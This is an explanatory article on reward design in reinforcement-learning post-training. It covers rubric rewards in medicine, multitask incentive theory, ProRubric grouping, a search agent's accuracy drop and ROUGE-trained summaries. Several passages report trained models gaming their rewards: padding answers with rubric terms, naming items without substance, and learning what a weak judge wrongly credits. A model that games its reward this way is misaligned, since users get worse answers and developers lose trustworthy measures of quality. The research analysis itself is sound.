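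Unlike a robot's attempt, which has a single outcome, a long answer can contain several errors and several strengths. The rule should still apply to whole answers. If answers with an invented fact score above average because they also cover more, training will favor them, even if the judge spots most invented facts.

### When a good judge prefers worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues found that replacing the weak judge with a strong one roughly halved the drop in quality in medicine. Judges working without the rubric rated overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the model trained with the weak judge 2.26 points below the untrained model, and the one trained with the strong judge 0.95 points below it. In science, the drop shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. So the weak judge accounts for much of the loss, but by these ratings, training made the answers worse even with the strong judge.

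The panel's comparisons for the strong-judge medical run show what remained. With the rubric in front of them, the three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. They also rated separate qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
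| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and his coauthors suspect the rubrics, which put about nine-tenths of their weight on presence-based criteria. After training, answers met more of these criteria but slightly fewer of the absence-based ones. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead.

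The safety results show the difference between rewarding content and rewarding a quality. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that answers met rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, the biggest gain of any category, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly. Advice to see a doctor is easy to add to any answer, whether or not the rest of it is safe.

Factual correctness is harder to explain this way, because the rubrics contained some criteria that checked for truth. Answers met 39.1 percent of these, up from 36.2 percent. The absence-based total fell only because of the other criteria in that group, which prohibit particular content. So accuracy improved slightly when measured by the rubrics, but clearly declined according to the judges without a rubric.

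### More false claims, or a larger share

The two measures of accuracy may disagree partly because of length. Over the training run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met (−0.01).

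That distinction matters because the instructions for judging without a rubric define a factual-correctness rating of 5 as one or two false claims and a rating of 1 as five or more. An answer with 20 claims, 2 of them false, would get a 5. If it grew to 50 claims with the same share false, it would have 5 false claims and get a 1. Under the same instructions, a long list with several errors should score below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. Part of the preference for the untrained model therefore comes from the instructions themselves.

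Counting errors per answer is still reasonable for medical advice, since a patient can act on any false claim, and the true claims around it don't make it less dangerous. A researcher who checks every claim anyway might care more about the share of claims that are false. Whether there is a category regression at all can depend on which measure the developer chooses.

The evidence for a link with rubric composition is also weaker than it may look. The team repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, where factual correctness fell by 0.42 and overall quality by 0.24. They note that these smaller losses fit HealthBench's larger share of absence-based criteria. But they tested the same trained model without training it further on HealthBench's rubrics, so those criteria can't have reduced the losses. Answers to these prompts grew by only 1.7 times, which might explain the smaller losses just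 as well.

Mahmoud and his coauthors describe their evidence on rubric composition as correlational. They trained each setup only once, so some of the differences between runs could be luck. They also acknowledge that the panel may share blind spots with the training judges. The panel's agreement with human experts concerns verdicts on single criteria, not which of two whole answers is better.

### Why unmeasured qualities should suffer

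Economists have studied a similar problem with employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss bonuses for teachers whose students do well on tests. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus might lead teachers to neglect those. In their model, an employee chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks that benefit the employer, weighing the pay against the burden of the work.

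Suppose only one of two tasks is measurable, and the employee does some of the other one without a bonus. For an employee who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

$$\alpha = B_1 - k B_2$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and $k$ is how much unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. If both are worth 1 and $k$ is 0.6, the bonus should be 0.4. When the tasks help each other, $k$ is negative and the bonus should be higher than $B_1$. So it's not enough to know that a quality is unmeasured. Someone also has to know how it responds when the measured one improves.

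Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case is a home contractor who divides work between finishing on time, which can be measured, and attention to detail, which can't. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is split. Any bonus for finishing on time makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on care, so care drops to zero. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract has no bonus. Reinforcement learning has no real equivalent of a fixed wage, and the closest a developer can come is to optimize less.

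Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled the reward itself, showing that optimization can drive omitted attributes to their lowest possible values. They illustrate this with a content recommender that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the reward counts only the first two attributes, and nothing can fall below zero:

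| Stage | Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete reward helps at first because the rewarded attributes start out low. Further optimization then takes more from the omitted attributes than it adds to the rewarded ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and the resource limit prevents endless gains elsewhere from making up for it. When the attributes are pass rates, the loss is limited because they can't fall below zero.

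Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea to AI systems. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to evaluation, and that it has limited effort to divide among them, with diminishing returns. They also assume that the system partly follows the reward and partly does what its designers really want. If a quality's true weight is $w$ and its reward weight is $r$, the system acts as if the weight were

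$$\lambda r + (1-\lambda) w$$

where $\lambda$ is the pull of the reward. A quality that the evaluation doesn't cover has $r = 0$. They prove that such qualities get no more effort than they would under the true weights, and usually less.

For example, suppose coverage and faithfulness each have a true weight of 1, and each one's score is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the reward measures only coverage, with a weight of 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the system weights coverage at 1 and faithfulness at 0.5. It then spends 80 percent of its effort on coverage and 20 percent on faithfulness, when an even split would be best.

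Wang and Huang present their result as showing that reward hacking is inevitable. It doesn't show that category regressions are inevitable, because the proof compares the trained system with an ideal one, and a regression is a decline from the previous version. If the untrained model had 0.3 units of effort and split them evenly, faithfulness would have received 0.15. A trained model with one unit would give it 0.2, so faithfulness would improve while still getting less effort than it should. Wang and Huang also note that the loss is smaller when qualities depend on the same skills, since careful reasoning can improve both accuracy and coherence. Their paper has no experiments.

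All three models apply only if qualities compete for something, and the ratings in Mahmoud's medical run fit that fairly well. Conciseness, which competes most clearly with completeness, fell the most. Accuracy fell much less, and it competes with completeness only if the added claims bring more errors.

A missing criterion has the same effect on training as a criterion with zero weight, so an incomplete list and badly chosen weights can be the same fault. In Mahmoud's rubrics, the criteria that checked for truth carried 3.6 percent of the weight, which could count as either. He and his coauthors suggest changing the weights on whole categories, adding criteria against specific errors, or updating the rubrics during training. If those changes stopped the loss of accuracy, the fault would lie in the reward's inputs. If answers with false claims still scored higher by covering more, the fault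 would lie in adding up the criteria at all, which is a rival explanation.

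## The case that adding up the criteria is at fault

A medical rubric can give the same weight to telling a patient to call an ambulance as to reminding them to drink water. Knowing when to call an ambulance takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while almost any model can add the reminder. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that this mismatch between weight and difficulty causes much of the harm that training on rubrics can do. Under a weighted sum, each criterion earns a fixed amount however hard it is to meet, so a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with unrequested advice.

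*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes the same criticism, and *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adds that a sum does not account for how some criteria depend on others.

### What a criterion pays

Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and all the weights are positive. If an answer meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected reward under a sum is

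$$E[R] = \frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i p_i$$

where $W$ is the total weight. A small increase in $p_i$ raises the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial E[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{W}$$

This rate doesn't depend on how often the model already meets the criterion or on whether the answer gets anything else right. With continuous scores, the rate also depends on the gap between met and unmet scores that *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes.

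Now suppose that a group of criteria $G$ earns its combined weight $W_G$ only if the answer meets all of them. If the criteria are independent, the group contributes $W_G/W$ times the product of their probabilities, and the rate for one criterion becomes

$$\frac{\partial E[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_G}{W}\prod_{j \in G,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

A criterion now pays in proportion to the chance that the answer meets the rest of the group. For three equally weighted criteria, in units of one criterion's weight, the payments are:

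| Criterion | Chance of meeting it | Payment under the sum | Payment in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 1 | 3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.54 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 1 | 3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.54 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 1 | 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 |

Meeting the hard criterion is rewarded 4.5 times as strongly as meeting an easy one (0.9 / 0.2). Within a group, meeting the criterion the model is worst at is always rewarded most strongly.

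This example describes the objective but doesn't prove what an optimizer will do with it. Even under the sum, the model can gain more from the hard criterion, since perfecting it adds 0.8 while perfecting both easy ones adds 0.2. Making up for a hard criterion with easy ones becomes a better way to raise the total when a rubric has many easy criteria that the model doesn't yet meet. That is plausible for the medical rubrics in the paper, which have around 30 criteria each.

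Grouping can also leave a model with almost nothing to learn from. If a group has ten criteria and the model meets each one half the time, the expected reward rises at a rate of 10 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.02, as the model gets better at one of them. The model would meet all ten in about one answer in a thousand, so nearly all the answers that GRPO compares would earn the same reward.

### ProRubric and the main result

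The paper's method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of medical care. The model then rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric still combines the groups' scores in a weighted sum.

For example, one question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns its 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), the expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that presents the situation as non-urgent fails the first group but can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75 percent. Meeting one criterion can't make up for failing another in the same group, but points from other groups can still make up for failing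 a whole group.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps and repeated each main run three times. Doubao-mini judged answers during training, and a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the results. Under the weighted sum, rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness on the held-out physician criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With ProRubric, coverage was 35.0 and appropriateness was 36.8. For a model twice the size, appropriateness was 29.5 under the sum and 45.8 with ProRubric.

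With the summed reward, most of the drop in appropriateness came early. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved the model every 50 steps, the score had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint. With ProRubric it was still 50.3 at that point, though it ended at 35.3.

In one example, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that advice to seek emergency care not get lost in a wordy answer. The ProRubric model's reply was about half as long and met both criteria.

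### Changing one thing at a time

To find out whether the sum was responsible, the researchers varied the reward and the training setup:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
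| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

The cleanest comparison is between summing the criteria and grouping them with their wording unchanged. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Its three runs varied a lot, from 31.9 to 38.8, but the worst of them beat the best run that used the sum, which scored 28.4.

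Halving the limit on answer length made answers 42 percent shorter and barely changed appropriateness. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test can't show what would happen at 3,000 characters. The partial-credit version is better evidence that length doesn't explain the gap between rewards, because its answers were about as long as those from the sum but scored ten points higher.

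The researchers changed the weights substantially, tripling the weight on critical criteria, removing it from formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalizing needless tests. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have gone from about 14 to 38 percent of the positive weight. Appropriateness still didn't improve. This was only one alternative set of weights, but it was a sensible one, and anyone who blames the weights would have expected it to help.

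The strong KL penalty helped mainly by keeping the model from learning. A weaker penalty (β = 0.01) did little for the sum, whose appropriateness score reached 27.9. With ProRubric, the same penalty raised appropriateness to 48.0 and kept nearly half of the coverage gain. So the penalty and the grouping may work better together than either does alone. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would lead the sum by at least 10 points at β = 0.005 and at least 5 at β = 0.04. The leads were 11.1 and 4.3, so the second prediction failed.

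Another control used supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate finished answers. The answers came from the same collection as the rubrics, and each had the highest rubric score of six candidates. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model, with coverage about level with ProRubric's. So the data alone doesn't cause the loss of appropriateness. However, this control changes much more than how the criteria are combined, because imitation training doesn't reward the model for raising its score. Supervised training also lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points.

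### Edits scored before training

The needless test mentioned earlier was one of several edits the researchers made to the untrained model's answers. They measured how each edit changed the rewards, on a scale of 0 to 100. These measurements show what a reward encourages before anyone pays for training.

| Edit | Sum | Grouped word for word | One overall rating | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
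| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, an answer that drops its key advice and mentions one more item would gain about 6 points, assuming the two effects add. Under ProRubric its score would stay about the same, and with word-for-word grouping it would lose about a point.

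But grouping didn't increase the penalty for omitting the key advice. A grouped reward gives no credit for meeting only some of a group's criteria, so under the formula, missing one criterion lowers the reward only slightly if the answer would probably have failed the rest of the group anyway. The penalty for a missing decision is large only when the answer gets nearly everything else in the group right.

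### Four domains, and one that improved

The researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. To compare domains, they scored answers to 200 prompts in each on the same four criteria. The criteria required an answer to deal with the main request first, fit the user's situation, leave out repetition and unhelpful material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Domain | Untrained score | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric |
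|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The paper explains that a model can add either the name of an item or real content that wasn't requested. In medicine, naming an item raised the reward about a third as much as adding unrequested content. In science, naming had no detectable effect, because the criteria require things like specific derivations, and 195 of 300 such edits left the reward unchanged. Unrequested content still added 10.8 points under the science rubrics, so training could reward padding, but the model had to write real science to get the points.

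The writing domain doesn't fit this account well. Its rubrics awarded 18.9 points for unrequested content, more than those for science or dialogue. The added content also lowered the pass rate on the criterion against repetition by 37.5 points, the largest drop in any domain. Yet the trained model wrote better, and two judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred it to the untrained one. Evidently, a total that rewards padding is not enough to make answers worse overall. Perhaps stories and essays benefit from extra material in a way that medical advice doesn't, but the researchers leave the question open.

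The domains also differ in their rubrics. Science has an average of 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the others have 27 to 32, all with positive weights. Four domains are too few to tell whether the subject or the number and weighting of criteria matters more.

In dialogue, changing only how the criteria were combined helped about as much as ProRubric did. In science, neither that change nor rewriting the criteria without grouping them recovered more than 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions that rewards broad coverage, ProRubric scored 61.1, slightly worse than the 62.9 from summing the criteria.

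The science results also give reason to doubt that the model misses the decisive point. On a set of 100 prompts, the pass rate for leaving out repetition and unhelpful material fell by 35 to 36 points, while the rate for answering the main request rose by 1 point. The answers had become cluttered without losing their main point. Many medical answers may also still contain the key decision, buried in other material. In one example, the instruction to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

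### What the sum doesn't explain

Even the best of these rewards left appropriateness about 17 points below the untrained model. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the sum across groups, where extra material can still earn points. But the version with a single group has no such sum, and it scored 36.9, the same as ProRubric within the margin of error. It did learn from a weaker signal, since in about two thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared, every answer got the same reward. Still, if the sum caused the remaining loss, removing it should have helped.

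The partial-credit version is also hard to reconcile with the derivation. The judge rated each group from 0 to 3, so missing one criterion didn't necessarily mean scoring zero for the group. This version did as well as the strict one, so the researchers don't claim that strict grouping is better. In all the versions that helped, the judge considered several criteria together.

That changes the judge's task as well as the arithmetic. In the grouped runs, the judge read a set of criteria and decided whether the answer met them all, so no program combined separate verdicts. A judge that considers the whole answer can also apply standards that the rubric lacks. For example, the single overall rating used the same written criteria as the sum, and none of them prohibited the needless test, but recommending it lowered the rating by 4.5 points. The judge seems to have added that criterion itself.

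The judge that gave the rewards may also have contributed to the loss. The researchers compared several judges of the finished models but used only Doubao-mini to score answers during training. A related model, Doubao-lite, passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 27.5 percent of the physician criteria before training and on about 45 percent after training on the sum. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar effect, in which a model learned what a weak judge would wrongly credit.

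How much appropriateness fell depends heavily on who scores it:

| Judge | Untrained | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 |

All three ranked the rewards in the same order, which makes the advantage over the sum fairly believable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also agreed with physicians' grades almost as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). It both wrote ProRubric's groups and scored the results, but using groups from another model changed the score by less than two points.

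When the judges compared answers without a rubric, they disagreed about whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in 67 percent of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80 percent. MedQA doesn't require a judge because its questions have known answers. Training on the sum lowered MedQA accuracy from 65.2 to 62.6 percent, while training with ProRubric left it at 65.1. With the larger model, both methods stayed within a point of the starting score.

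### Missing criteria or the sum?

One experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that the medical criteria are partly to blame, although the paper states that they are not. The researchers added a single criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

| Reward | Appropriateness, original criteria | With the added criterion |
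|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The new criterion raised the plain sum by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did, and it didn't reduce coverage. Combining the two changes by adding the criterion to ProRubric recovered 17.1 of the 28.1 lost points. These results also fit the failure of the new weights, since moving weight among the existing criteria can't reward restraint if none of them measures it.

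Three things give reason to discount this result. The new criterion covers nearly the same things as the held-out physician criteria, so the model was partly trained on what it was tested on. The researchers also weighted the criterion heavily, giving it as much weight as an average ProRubric group, or between a sixth and a third of the total when the criteria are added up. Finally, the criterion mostly penalized extra detail. The training judge failed 54.0 percent of the untrained model's answers on it. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised the failure rate to 81.7 percent, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1 percent.

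Incomplete criteria could still explain the worsening error, and the evidence for that is about as strong as the evidence that adding up the criteria is at fault. Changing the weights and adding a criterion were early versions of tests that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed.

In a better experiment, one judge would give a separate verdict on each criterion, and code would then combine the verdicts. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* separates judging from aggregation in this way. Some runs would add the verdicts, and others would multiply them within groups. Each method would be tested with both the original criteria and a longer list that prohibits particular failures, such as false claims, needless tests and buried emergency advice.

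If adding up the criteria is at fault, multiplying should help even with the original criteria, and training on the sum should still lower appropriateness with the longer list. If the criteria are at fault, training on the sum with the longer list should leave appropriateness close to the untrained model's 54.1, and multiplying should add little. The people who write the prohibitions shouldn't see the held-out criteria. Comparing models at equal coverage would also be fairer, since a reward that produces less learning will usually do less damage.

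### A search agent that got worse at answering

A missing criterion can't fully explain the problem when the reward already measures the quality that gets worse. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes such a case, in which a version of Qwen3-4B learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward combined F1, which measures the word overlap between its answer and the correct one, with a bonus for grounding, meaning that the retrieved text supports the answer. It then subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed searches. All five parts counted whether or not the answer was right.

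By step 1,000, about 88 percent of answers were grounded, and the agent made only about one search per question. The training score had risen steadily to about 0.50, but the average share of held-out questions that the agent answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8 percent at step 500 to 19.9 percent. The run broke down at step 1,302 as answers became too long, and again at step 1,416 after Verma doubled the length limit.

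A made-up example shows how a sum can produce this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a grounded answer earns a bonus of 0.3, and each search subtracts 0.1. The agent's answers are always grounded, and it is right 25 percent of the time after four searches and 15 percent of the time after one. Its average reward is 0.25 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.15 with four searches and 0.15 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.35 with one. Training would favor one search, and accuracy would fall by ten percentage points.

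To remedy this, Verma multiplied the bonus and penalties by a factor that is 0 when F1 is 0 and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. In the example, four searches would then earn 0.23 and one search 0.17, so training would favor the more accurate behavior. Verma reports that this change stopped the decline. An agent trained on F1 alone, without the bonus or penalties, made far too many searches and then collapsed.

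Verma argues that new weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere. That seems too strong, because cutting the penalty for each search from 0.1 to 0.025 in the example would also make four searches the better choice. So the case is evidence that the problem isn't a missing criterion, but it doesn't show whether the fault lies in the weights or in adding up the criteria. F1 is also more lenient than an exact match. If the correct answer is "Paris", then "Paris, France" gets an F1 of 0.67 but doesn't count as an exact match, so some of the drop in exact matches may come from a change in wording.

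The 6.9-point drop is also less certain than it looks. It comes from one run, and under Verma's own guidelines even a five-point difference from a single run is weak evidence. Verma tested a later version of the agent twice on 500 questions per dataset, and the averages were 30.8 and 23.1 percent, a difference of 7.7 points, which is larger than the drop.

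## Summaries and long answers: whether fewer errors of one kind mean more of another

Verma's search agent gave answers of a few words, which left little room to trade one error for another. A model that summarizes a long article has to decide whether to include each doubtful detail. Including it may make the summary false, and omitting it may make the summary incomplete. Some researchers conclude that making one kind of error rarer will usually make another more common. Others think this happens because the reward leaves something out, and that a better reward would prevent it. Developers have to choose which errors to live with if the first group is right, but gain nothing by accepting the increase if the second group is.

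### Training on word overlap

An early example involves ROUGE, a family of scores that compare a machine's summary with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighboring words they share. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even with other words in between. If the reference is "Hamilton finished ahead of Rosberg" and the machine writes "Rosberg finished ahead of Hamilton", the summary is false but scores a perfect 100 on ROUGE-1 and 60 on ROUGE-L.

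In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarize news articles, starting with supervised training on the reference summaries. One version then continued with ROUGE-L as its only reward, and another with a weighted mix of the reward and the supervised objective. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
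|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mix of both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries. One article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who did not start a race in Bahrain because his car failed. The model's summary included "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain" and ended in fragments and stray periods. Lewis Hamilton, not Button, had been beating Rosberg. This summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with about 42 for the supervised model's summary.

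The mixed objective more than reversed the loss of readability, so the reward had caused that loss. The mixed model scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 than the model trained on ROUGE alone, but ROUGE was only a stand-in for quality, and both human ratings went up. However, the team didn't ask the raters about accuracy, and the mixed model's summary of the same article wrongly described Button as a teammate in "the 11 races in Bahrain".

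### Precision and recall

Later researchers divided the errors in summaries into types. A common scheme has three: unfaithful statements, missing key points, and unnecessary material. Finer schemes exist, including one with eleven types for a related task, but most types come down to including something that doesn't belong or leaving out something that does. Precision measures the first problem and recall the second:

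$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct statements included}}{\text{all statements included}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct statements included}}{\text{all statements that belong}}$$

Suppose a document has 12 key points and a model can generate 16 statements about them. Eight of the statements each have a 95 percent chance of being correct, another four each have a 60 percent chance, and the last four each have a 25 percent chance. Each correct statement covers a different key point.

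| Statements included | Expected correct | Expected false | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 most certain | 7.6 | 0.4 | 95% | 63% |
| The 12 most certain | 10 | 2 | 83% | 83% |
| All 16 | 11 | 5 | 69% | 92% |

If the model always includes its most certain statements first, it can raise recall only by lowering precision. But a model may not choose that well. A summary with the eight most certain statements and the four least certain ones would have precision and recall of 72 percent, and replacing the four least certain with the middle four would raise both to 83 percent. Training might also help the model read more accurately. If its accuracy on the middle four rose from 60 to 90 percent, a summary with the 12 most certain statements would reach 93 percent on both measures.

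The trade-off is therefore unavoidable only for a model that already makes the best use of what it knows. When one error falls and another rises, it is useful to ask whether a different reward could have produced the same gain without the loss.

The reward also affects how cautious the model becomes. If a correct statement earns $a$ and a false one costs $b$, including a statement that has probability $p$ of being correct pays off when

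$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If the penalty for a false statement equals the reward for a correct one, the model should include any statement that is more likely true than false. If the penalty is three times the reward, it should include only statements that are at least 75 percent likely to be true.

### Three rewards that compete

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, studied roughly paragraph-length answers to ambiguous factual questions. The model received each question with passages containing the relevant information. Paid annotators marted three kinds of error in its answers: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent clauses; sentences with false or unverifiable facts; and missing information in the answer as a whole. The team trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and, for comparison, a single reward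 model on the annotators' overall preferences between pairs of answers.

In the results, relevance is the share of clauses without a detected error, and factuality is the share of sentences without one. Completeness has no fixed scale.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Overall preference | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
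| Three separate rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

Training on overall preference made answers more factual and more complete but less relevant. Training on the three rewards improved factuality and completeness even more without any loss of relevance, so making answers more factual didn't require making them less relevant. The reward models used to train the last version also scored it, which could have inflated its scores, but people who marked errors in 200 answers found the same pattern.

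It's less clear which feature of the three rewards helped. They entered training as a weighted sum (0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness), so a defender of weighted totals can cite the result as support. They also marked where each irrelevant clause or false sentence was, whereas the preference reward gave one score at the end. The preference reward model was also inaccurate, matching the annotators' choices only 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.9 percent for the completeness model on its own comparisons.

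Wu and colleagues still found that the three rewards competed. They changed only the weight on relevance:

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

None of the three settings is better than another on every score. Such small changes in the relevance weight matter because they can determine whether adding a whole class of sentences raises or lowers the total reward. Each clause adds the relevance weight if it counts as relevant and subtracts it if not, and each sentence adds 0.5 if it is factually correct and subtracts 0.5 if not. For example, a background sentence from the passages that is 90 percent likely to be correct adds 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.40 on average. If it has two clauses, each with a 20 percent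 chance of counting as relevant, they subtract an average of 1.2 times the relevance weight. The sentence therefore lowers the reward by 0.08 with a weight of 0.4, but raises it by 0.04 with a weight of 0.3 and by 0.16 with a weight of 0.2.

Longer answers had a smaller share of false sentences in Wu's task, whereas the medical model studied by Mahmoud and colleagues made more false claims as its answers grew. The source material probably explains the difference. In Wu's task a model can lengthen an answer by copying from reliable passages, while the medical model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

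The team also left out one reward at a time and tested the models on a separate set of questions:

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
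| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts. In both cases the unrewarded quality fell below its starting level, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would suggest.

Completeness was an exception, ending above the supervised model's level even without its own reward, presumably because the factuality reward encouraged the model to use the passages. Dropping the relevance reward also lowered factuality from 0.825 to 0.771. So rewarding one quality can improve another, and the trade-off is mainly between relevance and completeness, which Wu and colleagues compare to precision and recall.

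### A lower score for a better summary

Some apparent losses are faults in the metric. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded a model for writing summaries that follow from the article. A classifier estimated the probability that the article entails the summary, meaning that anyone who accepts the article must accept the summary too. The reward was

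$$(1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed}) + \alpha\, r_{\text{KL}}$$

where $r_{\text{KL}}$ is a KL penalty, with the supervised model as the reference. Nothing in the reward mentioned coverage or style. One version had $\alpha$ at 0.1, and a more tightly held one had $\alpha$ at 0.2 and less random sampling. Three people answered yes-or-no questions about each of 100 summaries from every version, and about the references.

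| | Supervised | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | Reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 41.8 | 44.8 | – |
| Average length (tokens) | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 | – |
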